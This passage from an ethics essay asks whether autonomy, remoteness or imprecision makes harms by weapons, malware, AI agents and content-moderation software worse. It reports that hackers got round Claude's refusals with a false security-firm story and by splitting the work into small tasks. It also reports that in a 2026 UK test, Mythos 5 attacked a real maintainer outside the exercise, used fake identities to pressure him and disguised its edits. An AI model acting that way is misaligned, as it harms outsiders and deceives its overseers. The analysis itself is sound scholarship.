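Critics of these arguments often reply that the machine is either a tool or an agent, something that acts on its own account. If it is a tool, they argue, the officer who deploys it does the killing. She can consider the enemy's status, hold the permission to kill that enemy soldiers have granted her, and act for good reasons. Anyone who says the machine is an agent has to show that it is, and a full moral agent could presumably hold the permission itself.

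Leveringhaus's argument avoids the dilemma more easily than the other three arguments do, because nobody can recall an irrevocable weapon, even if it is only a tool.

Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of his argument depends on thinking of the robot as the killer. An officer who fires a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom she will kill. When someone lays a mine, the victim hasn't yet been determined. If the people who use these weapons can still stand in the right relation to their victims, so can an officer who launches a robot. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people less comfortable with missiles and mines.

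He also thinks that the more defenders praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its user's intentions. But being good at choosing doesn't make something an agent in the relevant sense. If someone secretly follows a chess program's advice in a tournament, the person is cheating, not the program, even though the program chooses better moves than any human player.

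Skerker and colleagues grant that simple weapons are tools, and look for a category between tools and moral agents. They distinguish factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, from moral mistakes, such as misjudging how many bystanders' deaths a target could justify, and practical mistakes, such as missing because of fatigue. A machine without any moral understanding might follow the rules of war as well as soldiers do by making fewer factual and practical mistakes. They conclude that it could do the targeting itself without being the kind of agent that anyone can give permission to.

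This distinction shows that good conduct doesn't require moral agency, which answers half of the dilemma, but it doesn't show that the machine, rather than the officer, does the targeting. The accountant who sends her client's papers to another firm breaks a confidence because people there will read them, but if she runs the figures through tax software on her own computer, she hasn't shown them to anyone. Skerker and colleagues' comparison works only if the weapon is more like the other firm than like the software, and their critics deny that it is.

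Sparrow's second argument doesn't require the robot to be an agent. Even if the officer who sends it is the killer, she may be killing in a disrespectful way. Soldiers may kill an enemy but may not mutilate his corpse, even though the corpse feels nothing. Custom partly determines what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for that person's life. If custom gives the act that meaning, an officer who does it treats her enemy with contempt, whatever she feels. Sparrow acknowledges that this reliance on custom makes the case against the weapons weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty banning them.

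Skerker and colleagues object that weapons such as poison gas and napalm count as evil because they cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. That doesn't really answer Sparrow, since mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering either. A more serious problem for Sparrow is that customs change. Opposition to an autonomous defence system was already mild in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues. If people got used to such weapons, the disrespect would fade along with the revulsion, so anyone who thinks people should not get used to them needs another reason.

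### Mines and the missing decision

An anti-personnel mine is about as autonomous as a weapon can be, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child triggers it. Mines are therefore useful for testing whether people object to the lack of a human decision or to who is harmed.

A mine laid where only soldiers go could be improved in stages. The original explodes under anyone. The next version recognises wounded soldiers and lets them crawl past. A later one also recognises surrender and follows the rules of war as well as a good infantryman. On the view of Skerker and colleagues, the original is a tool, so whoever laid it does the killing and may have permission to do so, but the last version is capable enough to do the targeting itself, and it wrongs every soldier it kills. Skerker and colleagues could say that the original is wrong for a different reason, since it also kills the wounded. But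 an unwounded soldier who is still fighting would die in either minefield, and it's strange that only the more careful mine would wrong him.

The Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, seems at first to support the objection to autonomy. The treaty defines these as mines designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Soldiers can attach a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, to a tripwire or set it off by hand when they see someone coming. The convention forbids the tripwire but not the hand trigger, although the device and the injuries are the same.

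But the governments that wrote the convention gave other reasons. The preamble describes the victims as "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians and especially children", mentions refugees who cannot return home, and cites the rules that protect civilians and forbid unnecessary suffering. It doesn't give as a reason that nobody decided to kill the victims. The missing decision helps explain why mines kill so many civilians. A soldier with a hand trigger can see that a child is coming, and the soldier will eventually go home, while a tripwire may still be there twenty years later. This is a tendency objection to weapons that are autonomous, unselective and long-lasting. Leveringhaus similarly worries that autonomous submarines might keep hunting after a war because nobody could reach them to switch them off.

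The convention also bans mines that disarm themselves after a few days and mines behind good fences. I think caution about allowing exceptions explains this better than an objection to autonomy itself, because some mines will fail to disarm and some fences will fall down.

Anti-vehicle mines are stronger evidence, because the Ottawa Convention doesn't ban them even though they are just as autonomous. Nobody chooses which lorry sets one off, and the driver has no more relation to the person who laid the mine than someone on foot would. If the lack of a human decision had been the reason for the ban, it would have covered these mines too. The usual justification for the difference is that a footstep is normally too light to set one off, so they are less dangerous to people walking to a well or a school. Armies also badly want to be able to stop tanks. Anti-vehicle mines still endanger civilians,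 since a bus can be as heavy as a military lorry, and a separate agreement restricts how armies may use them. The distinction seems to reflect a judgment about civilian deaths and a political bargain.

### A pilot who acts from hatred

In a hypothetical strike that depends on a human decision, a drone pilot thousands of miles away despises the people of the country he is watching and enjoys killing them. He has orders to kill a commander who is directing an attack on a town. He identifies the commander correctly, waits until the commander is alone and fires. The strike is lawful, stops the attack and hurts nobody else.

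If killing is wrong unless the killer has the right reasons, this strike is wrong, and a machine would arguably have been better because it would have had no reasons rather than bad ones. Skerker and colleagues avoid this conclusion by requiring only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the killer uses it. The pilot could have seen the commander as a person whose life mattered, so on their view he was still permitted to kill him. But if hatred had destroyed that capacity, the pilot would be like the sadists in their example, and the same strike would wrong the commander. It's difficult to see why the commander's rights should depend on whether the pilot is unable or merely unwilling to care about him.

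One possible objection to replacing a human attacker with an autonomous weapon is that a human can still listen to the victim. A man who begs for his life might move even a soldier who hates him. That chance could be worth a great deal at close range, but a victim cannot speak to a pilot on another continent. He could raise his hands, and the pilot might hold fire, but engineers might also build a machine that recognised the gesture. Replacing the human may therefore take less from the victim when the human is already far away. If so, remoteness unexpectedly weakens this objection to autonomy.

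Sparrow's argument from Nagel doesn't clearly favour the pilot either. The pilot does have a relation to the person he kills, but it is one of contempt. A defender of the argument could accept that the strike is wrong, along with a great many other killings by angry or vengeful soldiers. But somebody had to stop the attack on the town, and if this pilot was the only one available, his superiors would have been wrong to let the attack go ahead because of his feelings. Though he is a worse man for his hatred, it doesn't seem to make this killing harder to justify.

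A pilot's hatred of the people he is watching would matter in less clear cases, because it may lead him to mistake a shovel for a rifle or decide that a man with his hands half raised is still fighting. That is an excellent reason to remove him from the job, but the worry is about whether he selects targets correctly.

### What the proposed rules would forbid

The ICRC set out its proposals in August 2026, in comments on a draft by a UN-backed group of government experts. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The table covers two rules in the draft and two that the ICRC wanted to add.

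| Rule | Source | Property it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| No use where attackers cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Experts' draft | Imprecision |
| People must keep judgment and control | Experts' draft | Autonomy |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | ICRC addition | Autonomy, when the target is a person |
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | ICRC addition, also in earlier drafts | Correct selection |

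None of these rules limits how far away an attacker may be or how safe.

The proposed ban on weapons that target people covers any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same wording the Ottawa Convention uses for anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's reasons also resemble those for banning mines. It cites the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would use the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and it expects armed groups and criminals to acquire or modify them. A person could accept all of these reasons without believing that death by machine is especially disrespectful.

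The ICRC also has ethical concerns. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes one of its experts as saying that weapons of this kind reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". But the ICRC (2026) doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons, and its two additions would allow a machine to sink a warship with 200 sailors aboard while forbidding it to shoot one sentry. That is hard to defend on grounds of respect alone. The sailors would have little reason to care that the machine's target profile describes a ship, even if that means no person is reduced to data.

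The line makes more sense as a rule about selection, because a warship is much harder to mistake for something civilian than a sentry is. But Sparrow points out that a ship may be so badly damaged that the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. It no longer threatens anyone, but it may look the same on radar as a ship that is still fighting.

Governments failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement, JURIST reported. The states instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding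 instrument or were open to negotiating one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Russia has a point if the only problem is choosing the wrong targets, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine selects them. But the existing rules are not enough if killing by machine wrongs even a lawful target, since none of them expressly requires a person to choose each target.

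But a concern with selection alone can also justify a new treaty. The law already forbade attacks on civilians before the 1997 mine ban, and armies still laid mines where civilians walked. Inspectors can check an army's stores for banned mines much more easily than they can check whether it will use permitted ones carefully.

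## Cyber operations, where almost every attack is remote

Hackers rarely need to be near the computers they attack. Someone who wipes a hospital's records may be in the next street or on another continent, and the hospital loses the same records either way. Because nearly all cyber attacks are remote, remoteness can't explain why some are much worse than others. Remoteness might still be something wrong with all of them, but comparing them with one another wouldn't show this. Such comparisons are better suited to testing arguments about precision and autonomy.

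A few attacks need someone on site. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, had to get into a plant at Natanz that had no internet connection. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence helped to get it inside. If the attack required no human act after his, and he was within earshot of the centrifuges, Stuxnet may not count as remote. But that seems to make no difference to whether the sabotage was justified.

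### Objections that fade and objections that grow

Kahn's argument that soldiers must share risk before they may kill has little bearing on operations that mostly destroy or steal data. The objection about surrender is also weaker, because the targets are servers rather than people who might surrender. Distance doesn't limit what attackers can learn about a target either, since someone who has broken into a company's network can read as much from abroad as from inside its offices.

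Victims can often hit back, too. Iranian hackers disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and many observers saw the attacks as revenge for Stuxnet. A state that attacks through computers is therefore less immune from retaliation than one that sends drones against people with rifles, though its hackers are usually safe from arrest if they stay in their own country.

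Cyber operations strengthen the worry that governments will use force too easily, because a cyber attack puts no pilots at risk and usually leaves no bodies to show on television. But a cyber attack can also replace a more violent one. According to David Sanger's 2012 report in The New York Times, American officials hoped that Stuxnet would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. If it did, the ease of attacking by computer may have saved lives, but it may only have added an attack if Israel would not have bombed the sites even without Stuxnet.

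It is also harder to tell who is behind a cyberattack than a drone strike. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, looked like the work of criminals demanding a ransom. The American and British governments didn't publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, and Russia denies responsibility. The United States and Israel have never acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet, which Sanger attributed to both. In each case somebody is to blame, even if it is hard to prove who, so these aren't responsibility gaps.

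Who carried out an attack can also affect whether its victims get any money. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya attack, and they refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Both programs spread from one computer to another without anyone choosing each machine. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, Symantec, 2011) estimated that Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, around 60 percent of them in Iran. It destroyed nothing on almost all of them, because its damaging part acted only where it found a particular industrial set-up, which outside analysts matched to the centrifuges at Natanz. Its developers also set it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

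Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed at Natanz. Iran admitted only that malicious software had caused problems with a limited number of them.

NotPetya entered through an accounting program that firms used to file Ukrainian taxes. It left computers unusable, and paying the ransom could not bring the data back. Andy Greenberg reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that it hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, more than 22 Ukrainian banks and nearly every government agency. One Ukrainian official thought it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which had installed the accounting program on a single computer in Odessa, had to rebuild 45,000 machines and lost up to $300 million. A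 White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. According to a 2020 American indictment, a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania went about a week without the systems it used for surgery and radiology.

The choice of a Ukrainian tax program and the timing, on the eve of a national holiday, suggest that Ukraine was the target. NotPetya also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which the attackers presumably didn't want. But Craig Williams, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, told Greenberg that the damage to foreign firms was meant to punish them for doing business in Ukraine.

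NotPetya was imprecise whether or not the damage abroad was an accident. If it was an accident, the malware failed to limit its spread. If Williams is right, the attackers hit some of the companies they wanted to hit, but an office in Odessa does not make a shipping line a proper target. The attack would have been imprecise even if it had never left Ukraine, because the hospitals it hit in Kyiv were not proper targets either.

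The two programs differ in aim as well as precision. NotPetya's developers seem to have wanted to disrupt a whole country, while Stuxnet's wanted to slow down one nuclear programme, so someone who thinks NotPetya was worse may be objecting to its aim. A stricter contrast case would keep the aim the same. Suppose Stuxnet's developers had released it against the same plant without the check for the right set-up, so that it broke whatever industrial equipment it reached. It might have damaged waterworks and factories in many countries. That would have been much worse, even though the aim, the distance and the lack of supervision were the same.

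Stuxnet and NotPetya also differ somewhat in autonomy. Nobody picked Maersk as a target, so NotPetya's damage there was clearly autonomous. Stuxnet chose which computers to infect, but its developers had described the equipment it should break so narrowly that they had more or less picked the plant, as people pick a cruise missile's target. A description that fits only one thing in the world amounts to a human choice of target, whereas "any computer you can reach" leaves the choice to the program. A more precise target description can therefore be enough to make software less autonomous in what it harms.

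Stuxnet's precision also doesn't establish that anyone was entitled to attack Natanz. The United States and Israel were not openly at war with Iran. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that some of the lawyers who worked on it thought the damage was serious enough to count as an armed attack. Stuxnet also caused problems outside the plant, since the owners of the other infected computers had to clean them up, and anyone who found a copy could study it.

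Neither program used what people now call AI, but Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI versions could be far more dangerous. They complain that writers on military ethics have concentrated on physical weapons such as armed robots. They compare a robot that escapes its owners' control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software needs neither and can copy itself. They also fear that states will build automated systems to retaliate if an enemy destroys their leadership, and will aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies because threats to these are the most frightening.

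NotPetya supports part of this argument. Nobody could recall it after its release, and the lack of supervision made its imprecision much more harmful. The two factors seem to interact, since Stuxnet was just as hard to recall but did little unintended damage. The comparison with a robot may be too favourable to physical weapons, though, because a mine needs no fuel either. And software depends on computers that other people own and can disconnect or repair.

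### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to break into organisations' computers. The report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

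People still picked the organisations, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, and decided which stolen data to keep. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target. In one example, the model worked for two to six hours inside a victim's database, sorting what it found by its value to spies, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

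That approval may have been nominal, since a reviewer who sees only a summary may know little about the people in the files. But twenty minutes is much longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's names, and the hackers had chosen the victim themselves and wanted its secrets. The decision to steal from that organisation was theirs, even if they never looked at a particular file before taking it.

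Anthropic contrasts the campaign with an earlier one, which it discovered in June 2025 and in which it says people were still directing the operation. A criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. But Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude had made some of the strategic decisions in that case, including which data to steal and how to word the threats. In the later campaign, which Anthropic presents as more autonomous, people approved what to steal.

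So comparing the two campaigns is a poor test of autonomy. AI did a larger share of the work in the later one, but that share measures labour. A burglar who sends a machine to empty a house does very little of the work but makes the only decision that matters to the owner. A figure like 90 percent therefore doesn't show whether a harm was autonomous.

The hackers overseeing the model also did nothing to protect the victims. The model sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This human oversight made the attacks more effective, and the victims might have been slightly better off without it.

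The hackers did have to get round the model's training to refuse such work. They told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each seemed innocent. Unlike the government in McMahan's example, they had to persuade the model to take part, but the same false story could work on every copy, and no copy could discuss the work with a colleague outside it.

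Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained to CyberScoop that the report described techniques available with existing tools and gave outsiders little to check. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, adds that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other organisations could use to check whether they had been attacked too. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a suspicion that the company had played down the role humans played.

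These are fair complaints, especially since an AI company has a commercial interest in making its product seem powerful. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had said that the model made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second. But who decided doesn't depend much on the disputed figures, because the same people chose the victims even if the model did only half the work.

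### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 an AI model attacked people whom nobody had told it to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models on a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

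UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst of these cases, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert and could easily have been worse.

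The model's written reasoning was inconsistent about whether any of this was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as concluding that the website hosting the project was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the project's developers as characters in the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether the model attacked only because it had made a factual mistake. They restarted the task from just before the attack, in a simulation that could harm nobody, and altered the model's summary of its earlier work. They made up to 16 changes, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. The rate of attack did not fall, and even with all 16 changes, the model attacked in every run they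 observed.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the same situations. After about four changes, it answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. So it could give the right answer when asked, but that made no difference to what it did during the task.

Adding a section that told the model not to attack worked much better than giving it the facts, and the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Three attacks are still alarming, but the drop is in line with what Köbis and colleagues found when they forbade cheating outright. Whoever writes the instructions may therefore have to anticipate each kind of harm and forbid it. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

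Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. The model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. People also make this kind of selection error, as the crew in Kabul did.

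More than one model failed in this way. The researchers built 100 other simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. The result for Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but newer Anthropic models also recognised more often that their conduct was being tested, so they might behave worse outside tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually described the results it received as fabricated and might have acted differently in a real exercise.

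### Who chose the victims

| Operation | Who chose the people or organisation to attack | Who chose what to damage or take | Did anyone want the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Its authors | Its authors, by describing the equipment | Yes |
| NotPetya | Its authors chose users of a Ukrainian program, and the program reached the rest | The program | Yes, though perhaps not abroad |
| 2025 espionage | The hackers | The model, with human approval | Yes |
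| 2026 test | The model | The model | No |

In the first three cases, the people who started the attack meant to harm someone, so the spring-gun cases apply easily. The people behind NotPetya didn't pick Maersk, but they released a program that would wreck whatever it could reach.

The AISI test is different because the testers wanted no harm to anyone outside the exercise. The reply that a machine is only a tool is convincing when the machine does what its user wants, but less so when it picks a victim the user had never heard of. Tools can also malfunction, though, without becoming agents.

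A human contractor is a better contrast case for autonomy than the two espionage campaigns. Suppose AISI had hired a hacker to attempt the same exercise, with the same instructions and internet connection, and he had attacked the same maintainer. He would have committed an offence, and the maintainer could have blamed him, whatever she thought of the people who hired him. With the model, she can blame only the organisations behind it. Distance makes no difference here, because she would have had the same complaint against a contractor in the next room.

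AISI did not intend the attack, and it says the extent and severity of the behaviour surprised it. But if foresight is a condition of responsibility, AISI's responsibility depends on whether it should have expected harm of this kind. It was testing how well models could attack computers, and it had turned off their safeguards and given them open internet access. It admits that it accepted the risk of such access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible to solve by permitted means, which may have encouraged the model to try others.

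That sounds more like carelessness than a responsibility gap, though it was fairly mild, since other testers commonly worked the same way. Anthropic may share the blame, because it trained the model. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving a model internet access and is introducing monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Anyone who repeats the old arrangement without such precautions will find it much harder to claim that they could not have known.

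## Content moderation with and without human reviewers

Online platforms delete posts and close accounts on their own computers, so they don't have to break into anyone else's. Most of what they remove does break their rules, but a mistake can do far more harm than the loss of a post. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes Yassmine Boussihmed, who spent five years building an Instagram profile for her dress shop in Eindhoven. Instagram banned her in April 2025, and she lost clients. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days. Platforms also report some users to the police, sometimes wrongly.

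### From detection to appeal

Suppose a woman uploads a video of police beating a protester. Software gives it a score of 0.8, an estimated 80 percent chance that it breaks the platform's rule against graphic violence. The platform's managers have set two thresholds. The software deletes anything above 0.9 by itself and sends anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human moderator. The moderator watches for a few seconds and deletes the video. The woman receives a notice naming the rule, and she can appeal. (The thresholds are invented.)

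Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid people at outside firms such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The process is remote with or without these moderators. A moderator who lived next door to the woman would see the same video on the same kind of screen as one who lived far away.

The system acts autonomously once a score reaches the upper threshold. If the video had scored 0.95, it would have been removed without anyone choosing it. Even when a moderator reviews a video, their approval may be only nominal if they have just seconds to decide. Whether the right video is selected depends on the score and on whoever checks it, while how far the harm spreads depends on the penalty. Closing the woman's account would remove everything she has posted, not just the video.

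Some detection software relies on judgments that people have already made. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, turns known images of child abuse into codes and finds uploads that match them. Someone has already judged each of those known images, much as an officer picks a cruise missile's target. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) explains that Google's 2018 tool looks for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. That tool therefore has to classify an image before any person has judged it.

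Correctly identifying child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may still lead to a wrong judgment about the person who has it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google suspended his accounts, and he couldn't get back into them for months.

It may seem that a platform without moderators must delete more innocent posts, but that depends on the threshold. Suppose 1,000 videos score above 0.5. Of the 400 that score above 0.9, 390 break the rules. Of the other 600, only 200 do. (These numbers are also invented, and the moderators in the table never make mistakes.)

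| | Removed | Wrongly removed | Violations left online |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderators check the 600** | 600 | 10 | 0 |
| **No moderators, software deletes above 0.9** | 400 | 10 | 200 |
| **No moderators, software deletes above 0.5** | 1,000 | 410 | 0 |

Without moderators, the platform can leave 200 violations online or delete 400 more innocent videos. A person makes that choice by setting the threshold that the software applies.

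### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube's software normally flagged videos for people to check, and every quarter the reviewers cleared millions of them, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept most of its reviewers at home in March 2020, the company began letting software remove many videos that nobody had checked.

This was a natural experiment. Outside events sharply reduced human review, which researchers could not easily have done themselves, while users remained as far from the company as before. The table combines figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Verge (2020).

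| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | About 7 | About 14 |

Users appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. YouTube therefore made roughly 161,000 mistakes that quarter by its own standards, and probably many more, since most people never appeal. If all removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would have been about 5.7 million. The true number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

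Distance can't explain the increase, and the missing reviewers may explain only part of it. YouTube also decided to accept more wrongful removals, especially for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It had considered removing only as much as its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Autonomy and precision therefore changed together. To separate their effects, YouTube would have had to keep its thresholds fixed and leave a random half of the flagged videos unreviewed.

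The first quarter may also be a poor baseline. The Verge notes that YouTube removed just under 9 million videos between April and June 2019, so removals rose by a little more than 25% over a year. Better evidence for human review comes from ordinary quarters, when reviewers cleared those millions of flagged videos. Software acting alone would have deleted many of them, unless managers had raised the removal threshold and let more violations through.

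YouTube limited the harm from its mistakes. It mostly didn't issue strikes, the penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that nobody had reviewed. It also assigned extra resources to appeals. Instagram reported no appeals that quarter, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. A count of successful appeals would therefore have shown no mistakes by Instagram, whether or not it had made any.

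The rate of successful appeals can also mislead. In a later quarter covered by Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube reinstated about 8 videos per 1,000 removals, slightly more than in early 2020. The success rate looked much better, having fallen from 25 percent to 15 percent, but users appealed more often.

### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem, and a nurse then asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them. The New York Times, which calls him Mark, says that a human moderator would have reviewed them to confirm that they met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account, and the San Francisco police investigated him.

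Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number too, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. The police found that "no crime occurred". He sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account. Much the same thing happened to a father in Houston that week.

If the reviewers really considered the photos, as they may have, these harms weren't autonomous. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that the company had consulted paediatricians about conditions that might appear in medical photos. But a photo doesn't show why someone took it. Google's reviewers and the detective in Houston were all human, but the detective asked for an explanation and cleared the father after seeing his messages to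 the paediatrician.

Suppose instead that a clerk in a photo shop had developed Mark's pictures. With Mark in front of her, she could easily have asked him about them, but she could also have called the police without asking. Being nearby may make it more natural to ask, but Google could have asked him by email.

More information doesn't always help. EFF says Google employees went through Mark's whole collection of family photos and found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. People who already suspected him may have taken it as confirmation, as the drone crew in Kabul took Ahmadi's errands. The search itself also harmed the family, because strangers looked through their private pictures.

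Google made the decision and stood by it, so this is hardly a responsibility gap. But Mark had no practical way to overturn the decision, since a lawsuit would have cost him about $7,000. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suggested that Google finds it easier to turn away people like him than to decide which pictures of children are appropriate.

Tsai (2023) notes in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* that Google later changed its appeals process. He quotes the case of a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She waited four months to get her account back, and Google restored it only after a reporter asked. Google now says that people review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped Mark if a person did review his photos.

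### Account bans at Meta

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, often for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Many blamed AI, which they believed was also rejecting their appeals. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one.

Some of the BBC's evidence points to human reviewers as well as automation. One former teacher, whom it calls Ryan, appealed for a month. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and upheld the ban. Instagram apologised and restored his account at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked about it. Complaints like these can't be used to estimate how common wrongful bans are, because the people who write to journalists are those who feel wronged.

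Meta has since automated more of this work. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a Meta spokesman said the new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had made all five bans The New York Times asked about.

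If those figures are right, they are a good reply to the objection that autonomy causes mistakes. But the total number of mistakes could still rise. If the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision, that happens once they make about 15 percent more decisions (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15), and part of the appeal of automation is that it can make many more decisions.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. This is close to correct selection, the share of the content Meta acted against that broke its rules, so about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower error rate for late 2025, when Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. The two figures are compatible because Meta takes no action against most content. The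 first is the relevant one for someone whose post has been removed. Neither shows how many of the people Meta banned were innocent, since both count pieces of content rather than accounts.

A fault in shared software can also repeat the same mistake for users everywhere before anyone notices, while a careless moderator can delete only so many posts in a day. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

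In March 2026, Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people would make the final decision on appeals against account closures. In September, a Toronto woman named Jasmine Ault lost several accounts, including a 20-year-old Facebook profile. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts that she learned her case was closed within minutes of appealing. If a person reviewed it, they probably could not have given it much thought.

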